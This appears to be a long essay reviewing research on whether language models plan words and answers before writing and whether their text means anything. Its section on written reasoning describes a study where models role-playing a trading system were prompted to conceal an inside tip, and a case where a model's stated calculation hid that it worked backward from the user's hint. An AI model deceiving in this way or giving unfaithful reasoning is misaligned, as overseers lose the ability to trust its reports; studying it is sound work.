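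Each network also contained a second correct route, which the model did not write. On short routes, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about this unused route as about an incorrect one, and on longer routes about 1.5 times as much. So a model can keep representing an alternative while it writes something else, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "habit". Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their own small models and measured what the activations had in common. They did not change any activations, so their results show how far ahead the information reaches but not how far ahead the models plan.

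Yan and colleagues ask whether an early plan survives as the text gets longer. They think a model is less certain how to interpret a human's prompt than its own writing, so its plan should start out based mainly on general expectations, change as the model writes more, and then stabilize. They prompted two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to guess the heights of 60 random British adults in a row, and tried to predict later guesses from earlier activations. Early in the sequence, the activations poorly predicted a guess eight tokens later. Towards the end, they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

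This resembles Galbraith's theory, in which each burst of writing changes what comes to the writer next. But the study only reads information from activations, so Hanna and Ameisen's objection about counting applies to it. Yan and colleagues also had the models always choose the most likely token, which can make a long list of numbers repetitive. A repetitive list is easy to predict even if the model hasn't planned it.

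Their second experiment is more informative about revision. They showed the models 64 numbers drawn at random around a hidden average and asked them to continue. Both models often started too low and then corrected themselves. When the average was 10, for example, the Llama model's first number averaged about −2, compared with about 9 when it continued from a list it had written itself. The Qwen model showed no significant difference between the two cases. The theory is plausible, but these experiments can't show whether the models replaced one plan with another or simply had more numbers to go on.

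### From a planned word to an intention

The best evidence of longer planning comes from one commercial model that outsiders cannot examine. The other models are open but mostly small, and all of them are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. If planning grows with scale, the leading models may plan further ahead than any model described here, but a trend in one model family up to 14 billion parameters is weak evidence for how far.

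The tasks are also short, and in most of them the model plans a single word. If a model wrote the tenant's email, we would want to know whether it had planned to complain about the agent's silence before it wrote the first sentence. Hanna and Ameisen mention that Nicky Pochinkov tried to read the topic of a coming paragraph from a model's activations. That is closer to the email, but a topic is less specific than a complaint, and reading the topic from the activations does not show that the model uses it. A better experiment would find a representation of the agent's silence before the email begins, replace it with one of the rent, and check whether the opening sentences then led up to a complaint about the rent.

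Even a successful result would not show that the model intended to complain. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for "green" that researchers used to change the line's ending also responds to the word "green" in many other texts. Hanna and Ameisen's features for "accountant" likewise seem to represent the word in general, not the aim of writing it. These features may have a kind of intentionality, but a feature that is also active when the model merely reads the word cannot be an intention on its own. If anything here resembles an intention, it is how the model uses the feature.

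In the rabbit couplet, the representation of a later word constrained the earlier ones, which is one feature it shares with intentions as Bratman describes them. But Anscombe's stalking cat also changes direction when the bird moves. Researchers could test a model for this by leaving the representation of "rabbit" in place at the line break, forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line, and seeing whether the model found another way to reach "rabbit". If it did, it would be pursuing an ending in a fairly strong sense, but it still might not intend to make a reader believe or feel anything, as a communicative intention requires.

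## Whether a model has settled on an answer before it gives one

The rabbit couplet shows that a model can settle on a word several words before writing it. People often settle on more than a single word before they speak, and can keep it in mind through a whole conversation. Researchers have looked for something similar in models by asking them to keep a secret, asking whether they meant a word that appeared in their reply, and studying the reasoning they write before an answer.

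### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a person playing against a chatbot that has agreed to think of an object. They think the chatbot will keep its answers consistent with one another without committing to an object, and when the player gives up, it will name something that fits them all. If the player then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which it could not do if it had chosen one at the start.

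Suppose the answers so far leave three possible objects, and the model gives "teapot" a probability of 0.5, "kettle" 0.3 and "jug" 0.2. The chance that two regenerated replies both name the teapot is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. For the kettle it is 0.09 and for the jug 0.04, so the two replies agree 38% of the time. A player who had settled on an object and reported it honestly would name the same object every time. Ten replies from the model would all match in about one game in a thousand.

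The test is more informative when the replies differ, because a model that says "teapot" every time may simply favour teapots whenever anyone asks. But occasional disagreement doesn't prove much, because sampling can pick an answer that the model ranked lower. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two open models on factual questions about records they had just read, such as whether a log listed more than five warnings. The sampling rules usually excluded the false answer. Where they didn't, about one reply in five was false, sometimes even though the model had favoured the true answer.

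Shkolnikov also explains why the models in such games cannot have made different secret choices in different runs. He told them to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and to reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run contained the same text, so the activations were the same too. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, so the difference between runs arose only when the model answered.

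A wordier reply might give the model more room to choose an object. If the model replied "Got it" in one run and "Okay, I've thought of something good" in another, its activations would differ, and each reply might make a different object more likely. Regenerating only the last reply controls for this by keeping the rest of the conversation fixed.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game and compares it to what the physicist John Wheeler called the "surprise version", in which the people answering have not agreed on a word and only have to avoid contradicting earlier answers. Something like the formation view is correct about the object in such a game. In the example above, nothing made the object a teapot rather than a kettle until the model wrote "teapot".

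### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested the idea by telling 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, repeating each question 200 times. If a model picks one number per game and answers honestly, the proportions of "yes" answers for the ten numbers should add up to about 1, whichever numbers it prefers. Most of the models nearly always said no, so their totals were close to zero. Any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the most likely answer to each question considered alone.

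A total near 1 does not show that a model made a choice, however. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but when the numbers were 1 to 3 it scored 2.18, meaning that it answered yes to about two of the three on average. With the numbers 1 to 20, it scored 0.08. Models answered yes most often to 7, which people also tend to pick.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model would keep the same secret target throughout a game. The model had to choose one of ten numbers or objects. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which target it had selected, and continued the original. GPT-4o changed its reported target at least once in every game, and on 43% of turns in the number game. The researchers had set GPT-4o to choose its most likely token each time, so random sampling did not cause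 the changes. They concluded that the model's internal belief about its target had drifted.

Shkolnikov objects that the model may have had no belief that could drift. Each new question adds text, and the model computes its answer again from the longer conversation. In his version of the game, the answers also changed when he only told the model to make a secret choice. When he added a line stating that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability and the changes almost disappeared. The result was nearly the same when a model sampled its own choice and he put that choice into the conversation. These results show that models can keep to a secret choice once it is in the text. They make his objection convincing, although he tested only two models and other researchers have yet to repeat the work.

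Another of Huang and colleagues' games is less conclusive than they suggest. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, and the researchers attribute this to its having no stored object. But when they told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games, and when they also gave it the correct order of the objects by weight and size, it did so in 72.5%. Many of the original contradictions therefore probably came from faulty comparisons.

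### What a hidden scratchpad changes

Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that a chatbot could easily record its object in a monologue hidden from the player. Many models now write hidden reasoning before they reply, but this helps in these games only if the model can still read it on the next turn. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning after each reply. A model might pick "jazz" as its secret word while reasoning and have no record of it when the player guesses a letter.

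This may be why reasoning did not reliably help in the earlier studies. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its reported number on 38% of turns without reasoning and on 54% with it.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model can play properly if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", which fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses "j". The model should accept the letter if its word is "jazz" and reject it if its word is "fuzz". But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to accept the letter whichever word is the secret, and it cannot be reliably right in both.

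The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that used "jazz" in every game could follow the rules perfectly without storing anything, because its parameters and the invitation to play would already determine the word. The proof rules out only a model that chooses when either word is possible and then keeps to its choice without any record of it.

Each model hosted 50 games of hangman under each condition. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation and, in one copy, asked the model to reveal the secret word. In other copies, they asked whether each of five words that fit the board, including the one revealed, was the secret word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

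| Model | Reasoning discarded each turn | All reasoning kept | Short private note kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The note was usually under 100 tokens long, and the model rewrote it on each turn. Four existing memory systems did no better than no memory at all, because they only store and retrieve parts of the public conversation, and the word had not appeared there.

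The models were less consistent when they played a patient with a secret illness. Even with all their reasoning kept, they passed between 16% and 82% of the time. Qwen3 32B scored lowest. It tended to reveal the illness during the conversation, which the researchers counted as a failure even if the model had kept to one illness throughout.

A scratchpad therefore lets a model settle on an answer well before it gives one. But we can still ask whether the word was settled before the model wrote it on the scratchpad. Baldelli and colleagues report that the secret words varied from game to game, so the choice was probably open until the model made it by writing the word down.

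### Arbitrary choices and ordinary requests

Thinking of a number is different from having a complaint, because nothing in the game favours 3 over 8. The player has to choose arbitrarily and remember the result. The tenant's situation gave her reasons to complain about one thing more than another. If a model's prompt contained the same facts, those facts might determine what the email says without the model making any secret choice.

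*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) defines a thought as hidden information that affects the output and is not a deterministic function of the visible input, which would exclude this case. Its example is a chatbot that claims to have secretly chosen rock, paper or scissors. By this definition, a model that always picks rock has a bias and not a thought. The test is sensible for an arbitrary choice but too strict for thoughts in general, because the tenant would still have had a complaint even if her situation had made it certain that she would complain about the agent's silence.

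To adapt the regeneration test to an ordinary request, someone could have a model write the tenant's email 100 times and count how many versions complain about the agent's silence. If 95 did, that would suggest the prompt had largely settled the content, even if the wording varied.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models open-ended prompts and measured how widely the topic of the reply could still vary. Models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had mostly narrowed down the topic before the first word, while models without this training had not. When they began the reply with text on a different topic, the model became less certain about each following word. They interpret this as a sign that the text violated an intention the model had already formed.

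That interpretation goes further than the evidence. In the same study, assistant models were also less certain when they read replies written by other models, including replies to the same prompts. The unfamiliar topic may therefore have had its effect only because it was unexpected, and the researchers trace part of the general effect to an internal measure of surprise. The narrowing is harder to dismiss because it was present before the model wrote anything, and it is evidence for the prior-thought view at the level of a topic. A model's failure to keep a secret number is weak evidence against that view, because few writers begin with an arbitrary choice.

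### Asking a model whether it meant a word

The software around a model can write the start of a reply and let the model continue as if it had written those words itself, which developers call prefilling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study, used prefilling to test whether models can tell which words they intended. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

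A model could reach this answer by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply, as an outsider could. Or it could use the activations it had computed before the word appeared, which contain information about what it was going to say. To distinguish these two possibilities, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before it reached the filled-in word.

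Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word significantly less often. It sometimes said it had meant "bread" and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The pattern had to match the word and be present before it. Adding the "bread" pattern only afterwards, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have the same effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest changes, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones.

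So the model's answer depended partly on its own earlier state, which gave it more evidence than the friend reading over the tenant's shoulder has. The answer could still be wrong. Lindsey got the model to accept a swapped word as its own by changing its record of what it had been about to say, much as researchers in the speech experiment got people to accept one by changing what they heard.

It is less clear that the planted pattern amounts to an intention. Lindsey recorded it from the model's activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, so it may include a readiness to say the word. But it may also represent bread in general, and a person who is thinking about bread can still say "bread" by accident.

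Another of his experiments suggests how to separate what a model is thinking about from what it is going to say. He told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. They represented aquariums internally as they wrote, more strongly than when he told them not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1 the representation had faded by the last layer, so it had practically no influence on which word came next. If someone then filled in "aquariums" as the model's next reply and the model claimed to have meant it, it would be mistaking thinking about the word for intending to say it.

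### How far to trust these reports

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and identified the thought correctly about 20% of the time. It never reported a thought when he had not injected one. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 out of 50 replies showed any sign that it had recognised the injected concept.

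Others have repeated parts of this. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Vogel found the effect in an open model with suitable prompting, and Rivera and Africa trained another model to detect 95.5% of injections without false alarms. Models without that training may not behave the same way. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates, also with no false alarms, and they think the ability comes largely from post-training.

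Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection test in large open models, but found that the models could often detect an anomaly without identifying it. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things. This criticism applies less to the test with "bread", because the effect there depended on which concept Lindsey planted.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a more serious objection. A model that detects an injection may have a representation of its own state, or it may only be detecting and reporting an irregularity. A word that the model was not about to say is also irregular, and planting the matching concept makes it less so. The model's claim that it meant to say the word might then show only that the word was not a surprise. G. and Lindsey provide some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They found that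 models can report when someone else has started their reply, but through a different mechanism from the one that makes them less certain after unexpected text. Even so, comparing a word with an earlier expectation would be enough to produce Lindsey's result, and people also make that comparison when they listen to others.

### When written reasoning decides the answer

The reasoning a model writes before an answer may help to produce the answer, or it may justify one the model already favoured. Shkolnikov's number game is a clear case of the first, because the model later gave whichever option he had written into the conversation.

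Anthropic's study of the rabbit couplet includes one case where a model's written reasoning matched its computation and one where it did not. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by 5 and round down. It worked out that the root was 0.8, as it said in its written reasoning. The second problem used the cosine of a large number, which the model could not work out, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. The two written solutions showed the same sort of calculation, but when the researchers traced the model's activations, they found that in the second it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4.

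Shkolnikov measured how settled a model's answer was before its reasoning stated one. The models played Alpha, a trading system that had used an inside tip and had to say whether it had received one. Some prompts gave Alpha only a motive for hiding the tip, while others also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. When the models had to answer immediately, this instruction raised the preference for hiding the tip by about 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other.

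He then let the models reason first. About 87% of the reasoning texts stated the eventual answer before he measured the preference, so the measurement partly reflected an answer already in the text. He therefore cut each text off just before the first sentence that committed to an answer. The instruction still made a difference of about 36 points in one model and 29 in the other.

Most of the difference between the prompts was there without any reasoning, so the sentence that announced the answer did not create it. But the models may still have used their earlier sentences, which Shkolnikov left in place. Averages over many texts also do not show whether any particular answer was fixed in advance. A stricter test would measure the model's preference before the first word of reasoning and again after each sentence. It would also replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer.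 If a model strongly favoured one answer from the start and kept to it despite the opposing argument, its writing would be following a decision the model had already made.

The evidence so far suggests that a model settles on its answer mostly through writing when it has to make an arbitrary choice and keep to it, or needs a result that it cannot compute in a single step. When the prompt contains a hint or an instruction that favours one answer, the model is more likely to have settled on that answer before it writes its reasoning. Asking the model afterwards is a poor way to find out which happened. Shkolnikov found that when a model had picked an option by sampling, its later explanation supported whichever option it had picked. The model reported a reason that existed beforehand only when he had put that reason in the text.

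If a reasoning model wrote the tenant's email, it might first write "focus on the unanswered emails" in its hidden notes. The complaint would then be settled before the email's first word. But the note is itself a piece of writing, like a writer's outline, and the model might have had no definite complaint until it wrote the note.

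## Whether text needs an author's intention in order to mean something

Suppose a language model wrote the tenant's email and never settled on a complaint, even in hidden notes. The letting agent could still read that two emails had gone unanswered and confirm it in his inbox. The email seems to mean something even if nobody meant anything by it, though some critics and philosophers think this apparent meaning is an illusion.

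### The poem on the beach

In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone who walks along a beach and finds a stanza by Wordsworth in the sand. She can read it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and, as it draws back, leaves the poem's second stanza below the first. Now she has to explain the marks, perhaps by supposing that the sea is alive and writes verse, or that erosion happened to produce these shapes. If it was erosion, Knapp and Michaels argue, the marks only look like words, so they are not a poem at all, even an authorless one. She took them for language because she had assumed, without noticing, that someone meant something by them. Later a submarine surfaces, and scientists aboard celebrate the success of their experiment, which gives her an author and lets her take the marks for a poem again.

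Someone who accepts Grice's distinction between speaker meaning and sentence meaning might say that the sea meant nothing but the sentences still have their usual English meaning. Knapp and Michaels deny this too. They concluded that whether a computer can speak depends entirely on whether it can have intentions. Michaels has since defended the view using Anscombe's account of action, so his version does not require the intention to come before the words.

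The example is persuasive about waves, but waves lack both intentions and any contact with English. The submarine supplies both an author and a connection with English, so we cannot tell from the story which of the two the marks needed in order to mean something. A language model plainly has a connection with English, because English texts shaped what it produces, but people disagree about whether it has intentions.

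In 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, the journal that had published "Against Theory", held an online forum on what the argument implies for chatbots. The forum's title borrowed the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues had used in 2021 for systems that imitate language without meaning anything. Lisa Siraganian sided with Knapp and Michaels and called the idea of speech without intention a persistent fallacy. Ted Underwood thought the models' success favoured older literary theories that find meaning in language itself, not just in what individuals use it to express.

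### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a similar conclusion by a more careful route:

1. A text has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of that kind.
3. So the text that language models produce has no literal meaning.

A chatbot asked for the capital of Spain might answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain." If someone told it that he wanted to pay in a cheque and go fishing on Saturday, and asked for advice, it might answer "Go to the bank early." Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that neither sentence means anything, but their case for the first premise begins with sentences like the second, in which "bank" could refer to a financial institution or the side of a river.

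In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement was false. If they are right, her listeners' interpretation, however reasonable, did not determine what "bat" meant, and her intention at least helped determine it.

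Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could be either woman, and the speaker's intention seems to determine which. It also matters for words such as "tall". A five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall is quite tall only if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age.

Nothing in "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is as obviously ambiguous, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. They argue that a string of letters has no meaning in itself and could mean something different in another language. Conventions give it a meaning, but the speaker's intention has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English, so we need to know which of the two Sita is speaking. Her intention is not sufficient, because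 she cannot use the sentence to talk about a car among Canadians who have no way of knowing that she means one, but they think an intention is always necessary.

This step is less convincing than the example of the bat. When two sets of conventions are available, something has to determine which applies, but it might be the history of the words rather than an intention behind each sentence. A model trained on English text and answering a question in English is not plausibly using a language in which "Madrid" means Oslo.

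Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that they may seem to ask too much of speakers, since a child can talk without any concept of a convention. They therefore require only implicit intentions, which a speaker need not be able to describe. On their account, Sita intends to say that there is an animal in the window if her thought that there is one explains why she says the sentence.

### Whether models have anything that could settle the meaning

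The second premise relies on how models process text. Tokenizers divide text by how often strings of letters occur, not by what they mean, and "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. Models with the same architecture can learn from images or protein data, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a language model can represent that it is dealing with language. They also contrast a model with Sita, who has to tell someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She thinks of the two places, remembers which train goes between them and puts that into words, whereas the model only calculates one token after another.

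They are right about the numbering but draw conclusions from it too quickly. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that only older systems represented "bank" the same way wherever it appeared. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite studies in which models distinguished between senses of a word. The model's activations at "bank" would probably have been different if the user had mentioned only his cheque than if he had mentioned only fishing.

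This does not show that the model intends anything. Whether it does is a separate dispute. Most replies reject the first premise and grant the second, at least for the sake of argument.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from chatbot text if it means nothing. They compare the text to a trail that an ant happens to leave in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by may read the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, although she knows nobody did. They call what she attributes to the trail ersatz meaning, and think we read chatbot text the same way because doing so often gives us true beliefs.

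They accept an awkward consequence of this. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. A reader who took this to be about cricket bats would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood the answer, because it had no meaning to misunderstand. Most people would say he had misread a clear sentence.

### Borrowing a name from other people

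Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce refer to things anyway. He relies on the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke made famous. On this theory, a person can talk about Barack Obama without knowing enough to pick him out. Koch imagines Martha, who has lived somewhere remote for years and first hears of Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Everything she has heard about him is false, but she still refers to him when she asks whether Obama is alive.

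On Kripke's account, Obama's parents gave him the name, and a chain of speakers passed it on to Martha. But Kripke adds that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she has not joined the chain. A model without intentions seems unable to join such a chain either.

Koch replies by distinguishing learning a name from using it later. We usually say "Obama" without any particular intention about the name, so for later uses it is enough that the speaker does not intend to use it differently. But when a speaker first learns the name, something has to ensure that they will keep using it as others do. An intention ensures this in people, and Koch argues that training ensures it in models, because developers build them to keep using words as people use them in the training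 texts.

On this account, "Madrid" refers to Madrid and "Spain" to Spain when a chatbot produces them. Koch extends the account to many general terms, but it does not obviously explain words such as "the" or "not", so it covers some parts of a true sentence without explaining the whole. "Bank" raises a further difficulty because two words share that spelling, each with its own history, and both appear in the training texts. Koch would have to say which word's history the model was continuing when it wrote "Go to the bank early."

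Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's causal theory, on which a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. If the main source for "Muhammad" is a famous boxer, they say, then a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. Koch can answer this objection because his version of the theory allows a chatbot to pick up a name from the conversation. The chatbot got this customer's name from the customer or his records, so the causal chain leads back to him. Koch can't give a similar answer for the man with the cheque and the fishing rod, because that man never used the word "bank".

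Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen had already argued that belonging to a speech community is enough for a speaker's words to have meaning. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her maths teacher, her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that models, like Lucy, learn from words with a history of meaningful use, not from mere shapes. If meaning also requires an intention, they think it can only be a very slight one, such as a general intention to belong to the community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models have such an intention, but they know of none that models lack it.

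Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention of this kind may settle which language someone is speaking, but not which sense of "bat" she intends or whom she means by "she". They are right, but they concede a good deal. If belonging to the community settles the language, it also settles the question they raised with "boot", and their case against "Madrid is the capital of Spain" becomes much weaker.

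### Uttering words without knowing what they mean

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Mitchell Green says that Koch makes the problem harder than it is. Green says he could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks") without knowing any Swahili, as long as he was sensitive to its grammar, for example by treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. J. L. Austin called this a phatic act. The words would keep their usual meaning, so Green could say something true without knowing what he had said. Dust that settled on a worktop in the same shapes would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing them.

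Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words mean what they usually mean. He thinks Bender and colleagues were entitled to say that nobody meant anything by the text, but wrong to infer from this that the text has no meaning in English.

Green's account covers every word in "Madrid is the capital of Spain", including "the". It also handles ambiguity plausibly. Some of the training texts use "Aristotle" for the philosopher and others for the shipping magnate. The rest of the sentence will often show which is relevant, but sometimes there may be no fact about which it is. The same would be true of "Go to the bank early" if nothing in the conversation or the model favoured either sense. But a sentence with two possible meanings still has meaning. This one means that the man should go early to one place or the other, not that he should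 stay at home. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples of ambiguity therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

Green has two objections to Koch's claim that models use words in just the same way as people do in their training texts. Models learn from statistical patterns, which does not seem to be how people learn, and they cannot look at a beach ball and call it red or, perhaps, apologise. Koch gives a good answer to both objections in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*. He meant that models continue a practice, not that they do so by the same mechanism, and someone who could not apologise could still refer to Obama.

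Koch's criticism of Green is less successful. Austin wrote that a phatic act involves uttering words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to require an intention. If someone coughs and happens to make a sound just like "go", she has not said "go". Koch also uses John Searle's example of an American soldier captured by Italian troops during the Second World War, who tries to pass as German by reciting a line of German verse he doesn't understand. According to Koch, the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends to produce sounds that count as a German sentence.

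Green can exclude the cough without mentioning intentions, because grammar had no influence on it. The soldier has the relevant intention, so his case cannot show what would happen if he lacked it. Koch also thinks a model's training can take the place of the intention that Kripke required, so he would need to explain why it cannot take the place of the one he finds in Austin.

### Meaning that comes from somewhere else

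Grindrod thinks much of this dispute begins with the wrong question, because philosophers have often asked whether a model's internal states could have content in the way that thoughts do. He argues that the meaning of words is a separate matter, because anyone who uses a word relies on a language that already exists. A model might therefore use words meaningfully even if it failed every test for having thoughts. He supports this with two theories of linguistic meaning, Gareth Evans's and Ruth Millikan's. Evans distinguished the "producers" of a naming practice, who know the bearer of the name, from people who only use the name. In Grindrod's version, models can use names but cannot be producers, so a model that uses "Madrid" would be in roughly the position of a person who has only read about the city.

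Grindrod is right that words and thoughts may get their content in different ways. But he still has to explain how using a language differs from merely reproducing its words, since a photocopier also relies on an existing language. He mentions that representations like those in language models have proved useful for translation and for distinguishing a word's senses. That separates a model from a photocopier, although a system could do both tasks well by tracking how words relate to one another rather than what they refer to.

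The meaning could also come from the people who built the system. Stone and Stojnić give the example of an automatic sign at a railway station. Engineers designed the sign to turn data about trains into sentences, though nobody intends the particular message about a delay. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots are different because no designer decides what a chatbot should say or which words would express it. When ChatGPT referred to a writer's essays as "those pieces", nobody at OpenAI had arranged for it to refer to those essays.

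This seems right about the content of particular sentences. However, the developers certainly intend people to read the output as English, or as whatever language the user is writing in. Their intention could settle that the sentence about Madrid is in English, even if they never thought about Spain, but it could not settle which bank the man should go to.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald look instead to the writers of the training texts for the source of meaning. In a 2024 paper they compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies mean what the original means although the machine intends nothing. They think models do more than copy, but they argue that models are causally sensitive to whether a string is intelligible, meaning whether someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copy keeps its meaning only because the copier leaves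 the text more or less unaltered. They also imagine a community that writes the same strings of words as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on this community's texts would presumably end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns rather than to intelligibility.

This may well show that Lederman and Mahowald described the causal mechanism wrongly, but not that the outputs are meaningless. Anyone who thinks words get their meaning partly from their history would expect identical models that had learned from different communities to produce words with different meanings, just as identical notes about a boot could mean different things in Toronto and London.

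### A name that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald themselves found a case that borrowing does not seem to explain. According to Stone and Stojnić, they asked GPT-4 to give a real historical figure a new name and describe the person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Since there was no earlier use of the name from which it could inherit that reference, they conclude that it could refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to.

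Stone and Stojnić answer with the example of a friend who plays the same game and writes much the same description. He had Paul Barras in mind but misremembered the history. In their view, his text is still about Robespierre. If so, a writer need not intend to refer to Robespierre, and the facts that the text describes can determine whom it is about.

This is effective against Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, but it doesn't remove intentions from the case entirely. The friend still meant to rename a real person. Without that intention, "Marion Starlight" might name a character in a novel whose career happens to resemble Robespierre's. In the exchange with GPT-4, the researchers asked for a real figure, so the new name may depend partly on what they wanted, even if it did not depend on anything GPT-4 intended.

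### Saying something one did not mean to say

Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise for human speech as well as for chatbots. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "Rats belong to the family felidae" by mistake. His statement is false, and he loses the point. Although he did not intend to use the word "rats", it still meant rats, not cats. Similarly, a doctor might text a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm" when the message was for the doctor's child. A nurse who then tests a patient is right to think that the words meant something.

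These cases show that a word can have its usual meaning even when the speaker did not intend to use it, or when it reaches someone he didn't have in mind. But both speakers were trying to tell somebody something in English, so the cases do not show that words can have meaning without any intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could weaken their claim to require only this general intention.

Stone and Stojnić instead offer a theory of which word someone has produced. As in Levelt's model of speaking, an unconscious process selects an entry from a mental store of words. The quiz contestant said "rats" because that entry was selected, and the entry meant rats because of a chain of uses going back to the word's origin. Two words with the same spelling, such as "racket" for tennis and "racket" for a noise, have separate entries and separate histories. Stone and Stojnić think models learn something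 equivalent. During training, a model learns to represent "racket" one way near "tennis" and "serve", and another way near "din" and "banging". Waves have no such store, so they cannot produce words.

On this theory, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence when a chatbot produces it. "Go to the bank early" means whichever kind of bank the model's internal state represented when it selected the word. If both senses were equally active, the sentence would be ambiguous. Researchers could test this with methods like those used on the rabbit couplet. They could stop the model just before "bank", strengthen its representation of the riverside sense, and see whether it went on to write about fish instead of opening hours.

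Their theory also explains why Sita's statement about the bat was false. She selected the word for the animal, so that was the word she used, whatever her listeners thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best example is therefore compatible with the view that meaning doesn't require intentions.

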